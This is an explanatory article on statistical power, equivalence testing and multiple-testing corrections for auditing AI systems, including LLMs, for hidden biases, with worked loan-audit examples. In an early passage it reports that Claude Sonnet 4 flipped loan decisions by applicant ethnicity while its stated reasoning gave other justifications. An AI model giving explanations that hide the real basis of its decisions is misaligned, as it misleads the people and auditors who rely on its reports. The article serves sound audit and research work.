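# Statistical power and false discoveries when auditing AI systems for hidden biases

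## What an audit for hidden bias tests, and the two ways it can be wrong

A bias audit of an AI system tests whether some feature of the input, such as an applicant's name or religion, changes the system's decisions. Auditors have tested credit scoring, insurance pricing, hiring software and medical triage in this way. They now also test large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because firms are trying them for the same kinds of decision. A bias is hidden when the developer has not disclosed it and the system's own explanations do not reveal it. The auditor then has to infer it from a sample of decisions, which can suggest a bias that does not exist or fail to show one that does.

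*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses "bias" to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by an attribute of the input, without the everyday implication of unfairness. For example, the paper reports that two of Google's Gemma 3 models approved loan applications written in a formal tone 3 to 4 percentage points more often than casually worded ones. A statistical test can help establish whether formal writing affects the decision, but whether a bank may reward formal writing is a normative question that no statistical test can settle.

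### Changing one attribute

An auditor's basic tool is the counterfactual pair, two versions of one test item that differ in a single attribute. In one pair from Arcuschin and colleagues, a 55-year-old janitor from Dayton, Ohio, with a stated income of $156,564 applies for a motorcycle loan. One version describes him as Caucasian, the other as African American. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, rejected the first application, and its stated reason was that the income looked implausible for a janitor and might indicate fraud. It approved the second, and its reasoning described the same income as strong. Someone who read only one of the two responses would have found a defensible financial reason in it. The model's reasoning cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

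One such pair is weak evidence, because a model that samples its answers at random can give different decisions on the same text. The auditor therefore collects many pairs and counts how often the decision changes in each direction. Over 1,490 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 approved the minority version 6 percentage points more often.

The comparison isolates the attribute only if nothing else changes with it, and a larger sample does not correct for other changes. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model write the variants, and a second model's quality check rejected 42% of the candidate attributes because their variants also changed other things. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, signalled race and gender through names alone, but they acknowledge that names also hint at social class and that a model may pick up the racial cue only weakly. Other audits add a phrase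 instead of swapping one. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) compares an emergency case with the same case plus one phrase, for example about the patient's housing. The extra text could itself shift the model's answer, so a neutral phrase is a useful control.

### False alarms and misses

In this example, a lender uses a model to approve or reject loan applications. An auditor has a list of 200 attributes that might matter to the model, from the applicant's religion to the tone of the letter. Ten of them shift approvals by 3 percentage points each, and the other 190 have no effect. The auditor does not know which are which. These numbers are invented but realistic. Arcuschin and colleagues typically tested 30 to 190 attributes per model and reported biases averaging 3.4 percentage points.

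Suppose the auditor tests formal tone first and gives the model 1,000 counterfactual pairs. In 900 pairs, the model makes the same decision on both versions. The other 100 are discordant pairs, and only these indicate the direction of any bias. The model approves only the formal version in 65 of them and only the casual version in 35. The estimated effect size is the difference in approval rates, (65 − 35)/1,000, or 3 percentage points.

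The *null hypothesis* is that tone has no effect, so the discordant pairs should split about evenly. The *p-value* is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 65 to 35 if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the test, were true. Here it is about 0.003. The auditor compares it with the *significance level*, a cut-off chosen beforehand, usually 0.05, and reports a bias if the p-value is lower. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the significance level is part of the test's design, while the p-value is a result. They also warn that a p-value of 0.003 does not mean there is a 0.3% chance that the bias is absent, because the calculation already assumes that it is absent.

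Another sample of 1,000 applications would have given a different estimate. The *standard error* measures how much estimates typically vary from sample to sample. It equals √((d − Δ²)/n), where n is the number of pairs, d is the share of pairs that are discordant, and Δ is the estimated difference. Here it is √((0.10 − 0.0009)/1,000), or about 1 percentage point. A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 1 to 5 points. The 95% means that if many auditors repeated the study and its assumptions held, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true effect.

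A *false alarm* is a significant result for one of the 190 attributes that have no effect, and its probability in a single test is the significance level, 5%. A *miss* is a non-significant result for one of the ten attributes that do have an effect. *Power* is the probability of avoiding a miss when the bias has a given size. With 1,000 pairs, 10% of them discordant, the power to detect a 3-point bias is about 85%, so the auditor misses such a bias about 15% of the time.

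The same calculation can be run in reverse to find the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest bias that a design detects with a chosen power, usually 80%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) computes it as 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the 5% significance level and 0.84 for the 80% power. The lender's auditor can therefore expect to detect biases of about 2.8 points or more. This minimum falls as the number of pairs grows, at a rate given by sample-size formulas.

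For a fixed number of pairs, a stricter significance level brings fewer false alarms but more misses, so someone has to decide which mistake is worse. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) treat this as a choice between certifying a violation, where the priority is to avoid false accusations, and screening, where it is to avoid misses. The usual convention of 5% false alarms and 80% power puts more weight on avoiding false accusations. It allows a 20% chance of missing a bias of the target size, four times the chance it allows of reporting a bias that does not exist.

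### When the test finds nothing

If the auditor uses 200 pairs instead of 1,000, the standard error rises to about 2.2 points and the minimum detectable effect to 6.3. The power to detect a true bias of 3 points is then only 27%, so the auditor should expect a non-significant result even for the ten attributes that matter. A non-significant result occurs 95% of the time when the attribute has no effect and 73% of the time when it shifts approvals by 3 points, so it hardly helps the auditor tell the two cases apart. With 1,000 pairs the figures are 95% and 15%, and a non-significant result gives some evidence against a 3-point bias.

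People still often take a non-significant result to mean that there is no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant test. A review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that misreadings of statistical tests were widespread even among people with advanced training. For audits that look for bias in a model's internal representations, *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends labeling a null result "underpowered" when the sample is too small.

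High power alone does not justify concluding that there is no bias either, as Greenland and colleagues point out. Suppose 59 of the 1,000 pairs had flipped in favour of the formal version and 41 against. The estimated bias would be 1.8 points with a p-value of about 0.07, which is not significant even though the test has 85% power to detect a 3-point bias. But the 95% interval would run from −0.2 to 3.8, and the data would fit a bias of 3 points (p-value about 0.23) better than no bias. An audit therefore has to report the interval along with the power.

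No finite sample can show that a bias is exactly zero, but an auditor can show that it is smaller than some stated size. The standard tool for this is the *equivalence test*. The auditor sets a tolerance, say 3 percentage points, and tests the null hypothesis that the true bias is at least that large in either direction, instead of the usual null hypothesis of no bias. Two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, compare the estimate with +3 and −3. Both reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies wholly between −3 and +3, and the auditor may then claim that there is no bias as large as 3 points.

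Lakens distinguishes four outcomes when an ordinary significance test and an equivalence test run on the same data. The loan model can produce all of them, with 10% of pairs discordant in every row:

| Pairs | Flips for / against formal tone | Estimate (points) | 95% interval | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Within ±3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 53 / 47 | 0.6 | −1.4 to 2.6 | −1.0 to 2.2 | no | yes |
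| 1,000 | 65 / 35 | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 | yes | not shown |
| 10,000 | 550 / 450 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.5 to 1.5 | yes | yes |
| 1,000 | 59 / 41 | 1.8 | −0.2 to 3.8 | 0.2 to 3.4 | not shown | not shown |
| 200 | 11 / 9 | 1.0 | −3.4 to 5.4 | −2.7 to 4.7 | not shown | not shown |

The 10,000-pair audit detects a real bias and shows that it is below the tolerance. The 200-pair audit could not have cleared the model whatever its estimate, because its 90% interval is more than 7 points wide and the tolerance band is only 6 points wide.

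Reversing the hypotheses also changes which mistake the 5% guarantee covers. An attribute with a true 3-point bias passes only about 5% of the time, while one with no effect passes about 82% of the time with 1,000 pairs. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, match the test to the auditor. An outsider who wants to prove unfairness starts from the hypothesis that the model is within tolerance, whereas a developer who wants to show that its own model is fair may prefer to start from the hypothesis that the model is outside tolerance. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, want regulators to require firms to show that their models are fair. Under their rule, a model passes if the interval lies inside the tolerance and fails if it lies outside; otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information".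 The 65-to-35 result would therefore be insufficient information about a 3-point tolerance, although it is good evidence of some bias.

The hiring part of Vohra and Ravikiran's audit shows what the extra step requires. Five language models ranked job applicants four at a time. In the first 150 sets of applicants, the gap between Black and White names was 0.03 rank positions, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.20. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had reported a ranking penalty of 0.067 positions for one minority group, which lies well inside that interval. The researchers set 0.067 as their margin, added 600 sets, and could then bound any penalty at 0.052. They decided to add these sets after seeing the first estimate, which weakens the guarantee somewhat, and they disclose this. They added no sets in lending and triage, where the smallest detectable penalties, 0.132 and 0.232 positions,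 stayed above the margin, so the audit neither found nor excluded a penalty of 0.067 positions in those two fields.

The result depends heavily on the tolerance, which statistics does not supply. Huang and Hooker take theirs from regulation, for example the 5% price gap in a draft Colorado insurance rule. Where no such standard exists, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researcher has the resources to detect. This is a doubtful default for an audit, because an audit with fewer resources can detect only larger effects and would therefore get a wider tolerance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* adds that a bound calculated from the data afterwards shows which effects the data exclude, which is a weaker claim than equivalence. Developers seldom set a tolerance in advance. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model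 performs as well as the original and found that none had declared a numerical tolerance beforehand.

### One attribute or two hundred

These error rates apply to one attribute that the auditor chose before looking at the data. According to Greenland and colleagues, any p-value rests partly on the assumption that nobody chose to present the result because its p-value was small. An auditor who searches many attributes breaks that assumption by reporting only the hits and treating each as a lone test. If the lender's auditor tests all 200 attributes at the 5% level with 1,000 pairs each, they should expect 8.5 true detections among the ten real biases and 9.5 false alarms among the other 190 attributes. More than half of the reported biases would be false, even though each test worked as designed. Corrections for multiple tests reduce false alarms but also reduce power.

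The calculations also assume that the standard error captures all the noise that matters, but an audit has at least four sources of noise. The first is which loan applications the auditor happens to draw. The second is that a language model usually samples its answers, so the same prompt can produce an approval today and a rejection tomorrow. The triage audit switched this sampling off, but Vohra and Ravikiran found that two of their providers' services kept some randomness even at the most deterministic setting. The third source is the wording of the prompt, and the fourth is the training run, since a developer who retrained the model from a different random start might get different biases. With one prompt, one trained model and one answer per version, the standard error of 1 point reflects only the draw of applications and the sampling of answers, not how much the estimate would change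 with another wording or training run.

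## How many test items a bias of a given size requires

An auditor can calculate how many test items a study needs before collecting any data. A design has 80% power to detect a bias 2.8 times its standard error. The auditor therefore picks the smallest bias worth finding, divides it by 2.8 to get the required standard error, and calculates how many items would achieve it.

If the true bias lay exactly at the 5% test's cut-off of 1.96 standard errors, half of all estimates would fall short of it, and the audit would miss the bias half the time. For 80% power, the true bias has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors out, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Let δ be the bias to detect, n the number of test items, and V the variance that each item contributes, so that the standard error is √(V/n). Setting δ equal to (1.96 + 0.84)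 × √(V/n) and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ² ≈ 7.85 × V / δ²

For 90% power, 0.84 becomes 1.28 and n rises by about a third. An auditor who tests many attributes needs a stricter significance level, which replaces 1.96 with a larger number. The design of the audit affects n through V.

### Separate groups and counterfactual pairs

Suppose the lender's auditor sends the model one set of applications in a formal tone and a different set in a casual tone, then compares the two approval rates. A yes-or-no decision with approval probability p has variance p(1 − p), and the variance of a difference between two independent rates is the sum of their variances. If one item consists of one application from each group, V is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂). If the model approves about half of all applications, V is 0.5, and detecting a 3-point bias takes 7.85 × 0.5/0.03², or about 4,360 applications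 in each group. A 50% approval rate requires the most applications. At 90%, V falls to 0.18 and about 1,570 applications per group are enough.

Most of that variance has nothing to do with tone. Some applications are strong and others weak, and by luck one group may receive more of the strong ones. Counterfactual pairs remove this source of noise, because both versions describe the same applicant. Score a pair +1 if the model approves only the formal version, −1 if it approves only the casual version, and 0 if the decisions agree. The average score is the bias δ. The average squared score is d, the share of pairs that are discordant, since both +1 and −1 have a square of 1. The variance of the scores is therefore d − δ², as in the earlier formula for the standard error. For small biases δ² hardly matters, so

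n ≈ 7.85 × d / δ²

If 20% of pairs are discordant, detecting a 3-point bias requires about 1,740 pairs, or 3,480 model decisions, compared with 8,720 decisions without pairing. The table gives the same calculation for other bias sizes and for a model that is more consistent between the two versions in a pair.

| Bias to detect | Separate groups, 50% approval (applications per group) | Pairs, 20% discordant | Pairs, 10% discordant |
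|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,200 | 15,700 | 7,840 |
| 3 points | 4,360 | 1,740 | 860 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 620 | 310 |

Detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many items, because the standard error must also be halved and it falls only with the square root of the number of items. Detecting a 1.5-point bias instead of a 3-point one raises the number of pairs needed from 1,740 to about 7,000. An audit designed to detect a 3-point bias is likely to miss a much smaller one. With 1,740 pairs, 20% of them discordant, the power is about 46% for a 2-point bias and 15% for a 1-point bias.

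How much pairing reduces the number of test items depends on how often the model would give the two versions of an application different decisions anyway. If the two decisions were unrelated, a model that approves half of all applications would give different decisions on half of the pairs. V would again be 0.5, and pairing would bring no reduction. If 20% of pairs are discordant, V is 0.2, so the auditor needs 40% as many pairs as applications per group. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.6 between the decisions on the two versions.

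The gain from pairing also requires the decision on every item. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on a software library for comparing language models, re-analyses the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Only each model's total was public, so the analysis had to treat the models as if they had answered unrelated sets of questions. After a correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, from 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant. Chandrahas points out that a paired analysis could well have found some of these gaps significant. An auditor who receives only approval rates from a lender likewise cannot run a paired analysis.

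### Testing and planning with discordant pairs

The standard test for paired yes-or-no decisions is *McNemar's test*, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the discordant pairs. If b pairs favour the formal version and c favour the casual one, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c). The auditor compares it with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, whose 5% cut-off is 3.84. For the audit with 65 flips one way and 35 the other, the statistic is 30²/100 = 9, and the p-value is about 0.003.

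The test does not use pairs on which the model gives the same answer twice, though the auditor still has to run them. In the 20% case, the 1,740 pairs yield about 350 discordant ones, and a 3-point bias splits these 57.5% to 42.5%. In the 10% case, about 86 discordant pairs are enough because the same 3-point bias splits them 65% to 35%, which is easier to distinguish from an even split.

The auditor usually has to estimate d from a pilot, and small pilots are imprecise. If 20 of 100 pilot pairs flip, a 95% interval for d runs from about 13% to 29%, and the number of pairs needed for a 3-point bias could be anywhere from 1,160 to 2,520. Planning with a value of d from the upper part of its interval is safer. The pilot can't be used to choose δ, because δ should be the smallest bias that would matter to the lender, its customers or a regulator. An estimate of the bias from 100 pairs would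 in any case have a standard error of more than 4 points.

The 6-point ethnicity result for Claude Sonnet 4 came from 1,490 pairs. With that many pairs, the minimum detectable effect, 2.8 × √(V/n), would be 3.2 points if 20% of pairs were discordant and 2.3 points if 10% were. Biases of 3 points, close to the average that Arcuschin and colleagues reported, are therefore near the limit of what an audit of that size can detect.

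### Comparing groups of real people, with a tolerance

Counterfactual pairs answer a question about the model's response to an edited input. Some audits ask something else, for example whether a model makes more errors on Black applicants than on white ones as they actually appear in the data. No application then has a twin, and the auditor is back to separate groups. Singh and colleagues give a formula for this case that also allows for a tolerance:

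n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₁²/p₁ + σ₂²/(1 − p₁)) / (τ − U)²

Here n is the total over both groups, p₁ is the share of items from group 1, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the chosen metric in each group, τ is the gap the audit should detect, and U is the gap the auditor will tolerate. With U at zero, two groups of equal size and 50% approval, the formula gives 8,720 applications, as in the loan example. If the auditor tolerates a gap of 1 point, the audit must detect a difference of 2 points instead of 3, and the total rises to about 19,600. Singh and colleagues state the hypothesis in one direction, that the gap exceeds U, but use the two-sided cut-off of 1.96. An auditor who wants a one-sided test at the 5% level could use 1.645 and would need about a fifth fewer items.

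The formula also shows how to divide the items between the groups. The total is smallest when each group's share of the items is proportional to the standard deviation of its results. For approval rates of 50% and 90%, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, so the first group should get 62.5% of the items. The groups' sizes in the population don't affect this split. Singh and colleagues work through an example in which a model uses US census survey data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Black respondents make up 7% of the data, and the model predicts a high income for 35% of them and 44% of white respondents. The two standard deviations are almost equal, so the best split is close to half and half, and 855 people are enough to detect the 9-point gap. A random sample with 7% Black respondents would need about 3,200 people.

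A gap in the rate of positive predictions is a gap in *demographic parity*. The paper compares it with the gap in the *true positive rate*, the share of people with high incomes whom the model correctly identifies. That rate was 79% for white respondents and 68% for Black respondents, and detecting the difference took 1,379 people, about 1.6 times the 855 needed for demographic parity. It took more mainly because only people with high incomes count towards a true positive rate, so its variance is divided by their share. The true positive rate would need a bit over twice the sample if the gaps were the same size, but its gap was 11 points and the demographic parity gap was 9, and larger gaps take fewer people to detect.

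The sample sizes required for other metrics in the same example vary much more widely. Detecting a 3-point gap in the true negative rate requires 6,540 people, while detecting a 0.3-point gap in negative predictive value, the share of low-income predictions that are correct, requires 846,671. Singh and colleagues set each target equal to the gap they had already measured and offer the numbers only as illustrations. In a real audit, a 0.3-point gap would rarely be worth looking for.

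### Several answers to each item

An auditor can also ask a language model for several decisions on the same text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, provides a sample-size formula that allows for this. It was written for two models that answer the same questions, but it also fits one model that decides on two versions of the same application:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

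K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers the auditor collects for each version. Each version of an application has its own probability of approval. For one applicant, the formal version might have a probability of 0.70 and the casual version 0.64, a difference of 6 percentage points. For another applicant, the difference might be zero. The term ω² is the variance of these differences across applications, so it measures how much the bias varies between items. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are the average sampling noise, which is the variance of the model's answers to the same text.

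With one answer per version and yes-or-no decisions, the three terms add up to d − δ², and Miller's formula becomes the formula for counterfactual pairs. A discordant share of 20% can therefore come from a fully consistent model that responds to tone in some applications but not in others, or from a model that has the same small bias everywhere and flips mostly at random. Collecting more answers per version reduces only the sampling noise, so it lowers the number of pairs needed for the second model but not for the first. If sampling noise and real differences between applications contributed equally to the variance, five answers per version would cut the 1,740 pairs to about 1,040. Measuring each source's share in a particular model requires repeated runs.

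Miller illustrates the formula with two models whose scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no sampling noise and a correlation of 0.5. The arithmetic in the version dated 4 November 2024 contains a slip. Each set of scores has variance 1/12, and a correlation of 0.5 makes the covariance 1/24, so

ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12

That version prints 1/9, which leads to 969 questions for a 3-point difference and the advice that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. With 1/12, the formula gives 727. A second example, with 198 questions and added sampling noise, also uses 1/9. In it, taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The corrected values are 12.9 and 6.8. The formula is correct, and the error makes the examples too cautious. When both sets of scores have the same variance, pairing reduces the variance of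 the difference by a fraction equal to their correlation, which is one half in the corrected example.

In all these formulas, the number of items means the number of independent items. Ten rewordings of one loan application do not count as ten, and an audit that includes them has to use a standard error that allows for clustering within each application.

### When the normal approximation fails

The formulas assume that the estimated bias is normally distributed around its true value. This is nearly true for averages over many items, by the central limit theorem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well the assumption holds in smaller samples. They simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with a known true success rate, and counted how often a 95% interval contained that rate. The usual normal interval contained it 92.5% of the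 time with 100 questions and did worse with fewer.

The failure is easiest to see at the extremes. If a model approves all of 20 applications, the estimated variance is zero and the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that no uncertainty remains. The *Wilson interval*, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 84% to 100%. It contains the true approval rates that would make the observed result reasonably likely, using the variance that each of those rates implies. Their other recommendation, a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, performed about as well.

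Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a broader set of simulations for the evalstats software package. On artificial yes-or-no data with success rates from 2% to 98%, the normal interval contained the true rate only 69% of the time with 15 items and 91% with 100, while the Wilson interval stayed close to 95% throughout. The artificial data included many extreme rates, however, and the normal interval did better in small samples from real benchmark results, reaching 85% with 15 items and 95% with 100. An auditor with a thousand applications and moderate approval rates can therefore rely on the normal formulas for the overall rate, but may need other methods after splitting the results by loan type or region.

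Whether a sample of counterfactual pairs is large enough depends on the number of discordant pairs more than on the total, and a consistent model produces few. Suppose the model makes the same decision on both versions in all of 100 pairs. The estimated bias and its standard error are both zero, but this doesn't prove that tone has no effect. If the true share of discordant pairs were 3%, a sample of 100 would still contain none about 5% of the time. Those 3% could all favour the same version, so the data are compatible with a bias of almost 3 percentage points.

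Bonett and Price's interval deals with this by adding one flip in each direction, and two pairs to the total, before applying the normal formula. For 100 pairs with no flips, it runs from −2.7 to 2.7 points. In Arawjo's simulations of paired data, it contained the true difference in at least 91% of runs in every scenario, and in 97% to 99% on average at each sample size. Arawjo advises strongly against the *bootstrap*, a popular method that builds an interval by repeatedly resampling the observed data. The basic bootstrap interval contained the true difference in 63% of runs with 15 simulated pairs and 89% with 100. Resampling cannot help when the data contain no flips, because every new sample will also contain none.

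The chi-squared version of McNemar's test has a similar weakness. The exact version avoids the approximation by treating each discordant pair as a fair coin toss and adding the probabilities of all splits at least as uneven as the observed one. Five flips in the same direction give an exact p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, so an audit with fewer than six discordant pairs cannot reach significance at the 5% level, however many pairs it tested.

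Because only whole numbers of flips are possible, the exact test's false-alarm rate is usually well below the stated 5%, which also makes the test miss more real differences. In Arawjo's artificial data with 20 to 100 pairs, the false-alarm rate averaged 1%, and the test found 28% of the real differences. The *mid-p* version, which evalstats uses by default, counts only half of the probability of the observed split. It found 33% of the real differences, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. Its false-alarm rate can exceed 5% in unfavourable cases, and reached about 8% in the worst simulated case.

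The choice of test can determine whether an audit reports a significant bias. If an audit finds 12 flips towards formal tone and 4 towards casual, the chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.046, the mid-p test 0.049 and the exact test 0.077. Chandrahas's library applies the exact test below 25 discordant pairs, so its McNemar test would report no significant bias where evalstats would report one. Neither library is wrong, as the evidence is borderline. The auditor has to choose the test before seeing the data.

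### Finding the sample size by simulation

When no formula fits the planned test, the auditor can find its power by simulation. For the loan audit, a program would generate thousands of imaginary audits of 860 pairs, in which 6.5% of pairs flip towards formal tone and 3.5% towards casual. It would run the exact test on each audit, and the share of significant results is the power. For this design the power is about 77%, a little below the 80% calculated with the normal formula, and adding about 60 pairs would raise it to 80%. Running the program with other values of d shows how much the plan depends on the pilot.

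Chandrahas's library offers a quick formula and a simulation. The formula is the one for separate groups, so for the loan example it would return 4,360 pairs instead of 1,740. The simulation lets the user set how strongly the two sets of results are linked, but Chandrahas describes that setting as a simplification whose results are only indicative. A direct simulation of flips in each direction suits a counterfactual audit better.

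For some metrics, simulation is the only practical way to find the required sample size. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, studied ABROCA, a measure researchers use to check whether models that predict students' results work equally well for different groups. A ROC curve shows how many true positives a model finds at each rate of false positives, and ABROCA is the area between two groups' curves. An area cannot be negative, so chance alone pushes the measure above zero even when the model treats both groups alike. Borchers compared simulated ABROCA values with several standard distributions, and none fitted.

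The proposed solution is a *randomization test*, which shuffles the group labels many times and recalculates ABROCA after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffled values that exceed the real one. To find the test's power, Borchers repeated it on simulated data with a known gap between the groups in the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With 1,000 students in the test set, half from each group, the power reached 80% only for gaps of 0.1 or more. A gap of 0.05 often needed well over 2,000 students.

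Test sets in educational research rarely exceed 2,000 students, and the groups are seldom equal in size. When Borchers made one group nine times as large as the other, or one outcome nine times as common, the power to detect a gap of 0.1 stayed low even with 2,000 students. Many published studies that found an educational model fair would therefore probably have missed a moderate bias. A larger test set does not help much if nearly all the added students belong to the majority group, so Borchers suggests pooling data from several institutions or sampling more students from the smaller group.

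## How searching many attributes and checking early produce false findings

When the lender's auditor tests all 200 attributes at the 5% level, the 190 with no effect produce 9.5 false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms is below one in 10,000. Lower power raises the share of reported biases that are false, from 54% at 80% power, when the auditor finds eight of the ten real biases, to 76% at 30% power, when the auditor finds three. A smaller audit therefore gives a less trustworthy list, although each of its tests has the same 5% false-alarm rate.

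The share of findings that are false also depends on how many attributes have a real effect. If 100 of the 200 did, tests with 80% power would give 80 true findings and five false ones. An auditor who searches widely because nobody knows where the biases are can't assume that so many attributes matter.

### Ten p-values and three corrections

Statistical procedures for sets of tests differ mainly in the kind of error they limit, as Hemerik (2026) explains in *Multiple Testing*. Some limit the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false alarm in the whole set. Others limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. Limiting the false discovery rate is more lenient because it allows some false alarms in a long list of true findings.

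Suppose ten tests give the p-values below. Five of them are under 0.05. The other columns show the cut-off that each correction sets.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
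| 6 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| Findings | 5 uncorrected | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 here, and only the smallest p-value passes. For the 200 loan attributes, the cut-off is 0.00025. Each of the 190 harmless attributes then has a 0.025% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of these chances, 190 × 0.025% = 4.75%. This limit holds however much the attributes overlap, because it does not depend on how the tests are related.

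*Holm's method*, from 1979, gives the same guarantee with slightly easier cut-offs. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here 0.0004 passes and 0.006 narrowly fails, so Holm's method also reports one finding. The guarantee still holds with the easier cut-offs. Suppose seven of the ten attributes are harmless. Before its first false alarm, the method can have reported only attributes with real effects, so at least seven tests remain and the cut-off is at most 0.05/7. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the seven harmless attributes to have a p-value below 0.05/7, which has at most a 5% chance.

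Holm's method never yields fewer findings than Bonferroni's, but it rarely yields more when most of the attributes searched are harmless. In the loan audit, Holm's cut-off would have risen only from 0.00025 to 0.00026, even after all ten real biases had been found.

The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, from 1995, gives the kth smallest of the ten p-values a cut-off of 0.05 × k/10. The auditor finds the largest p-value within its cut-off and reports that test and all those with smaller p-values. The fourth p-value is the last to pass, with 0.019 against 0.020, so there are four findings. If the third had been 0.016, it would have missed its own cut-off of 0.015 but would still count, because the fourth passes. The cut-offs are set this way because ten harmless attributes tested at 0.02 would give 0.2 false alarms on average, which is 5% of four findings.

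When the tests are independent, this procedure keeps the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false findings over many audits, at or below 5%. If one of these four findings were false, this audit's share would be 25%. The finding with a p-value of 0.019 is more likely to be false than the one with a p-value of 0.0004.

### When attributes overlap

The attributes tested in a real audit are seldom independent. In the hiring audit, Arcuschin and colleagues report six versions of gender among the significant attributes. Some changed the pronouns, some the first name, and some added a phrase such as "male Director".

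Suppose the 190 harmless loan attributes were really only 19, each tested in ten wordings that always gave the same result. The expected number of false alarms would still be 9.5, but they would come in batches of ten. About 38% of audits would have none, and the rest would have ten, twenty or more. Each batch would be one chance result counted ten times, even though ten significant results in the same direction look like strong confirmation.

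The Bonferroni correction is still valid in this case, but it is much stricter than necessary because the true family-wise error rate is about 0.5%. An auditor who knows nothing about the overlap cannot safely relax the correction, because the error rate reaches the Bonferroni bound under some patterns of dependence, as Benditkis, Heesen and Janssen (2015) note in *The false discovery rate (FDR) of multiple tests in a class room*.

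Resampling methods can measure the overlap in the data instead, which Hemerik points out can make them much more powerful. In one such method, *maxT*, an auditor who used the same applications for every attribute would toss a coin for each application and, on heads, swap its two versions for all 200 attributes at once. They would then recompute the 200 test statistics, record the largest, and repeat this thousands of times. The cut-off is the value that the largest statistic exceeds in 5% of the rounds. With ten identical wordings of each attribute, it would be about 3.0 standard errors, compared with 3.7 under Bonferroni.

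Dependence between tests can push the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure's false discovery rate above its 5% limit. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) reviews the known results. The limit still holds under a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, a low p-value for one harmless attribute makes low p-values for the others more likely. Under other kinds of dependence, the rate can be substantially higher. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version keeps the limit under any dependence by dividing the significance level by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. The divisor is 2.9 for ten tests and 5.9 for 200. This reduces power, and *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) describes the loss as substantial. On the ten p-values above, the Benjamini-Yekutieli version reports one finding instead of four.

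### Flagging overlapping groups of people

When an auditor searches groups of real people, the groups inevitably overlap, as Black defendants, Black women and Black women under 25 do. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed a method for auditing overlapping groups and applied it to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They divided 6,781 people by race, sex and age into about 50 groups (the paper gives both 48 and 58). They wanted to flag every group whose false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS rated high-risk, was more than 5 percentage points above the average.

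The method first measures the gap between each group and the average. It then recalculates every gap in many bootstrap resamples of the data, and the spread of the results gives each group's standard error. To get a group's p-value, the method subtracts 5 points from the observed gap, divides the difference by the standard error, and finds the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the result. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then selects the groups to flag, here with a false discovery rate of 10%.

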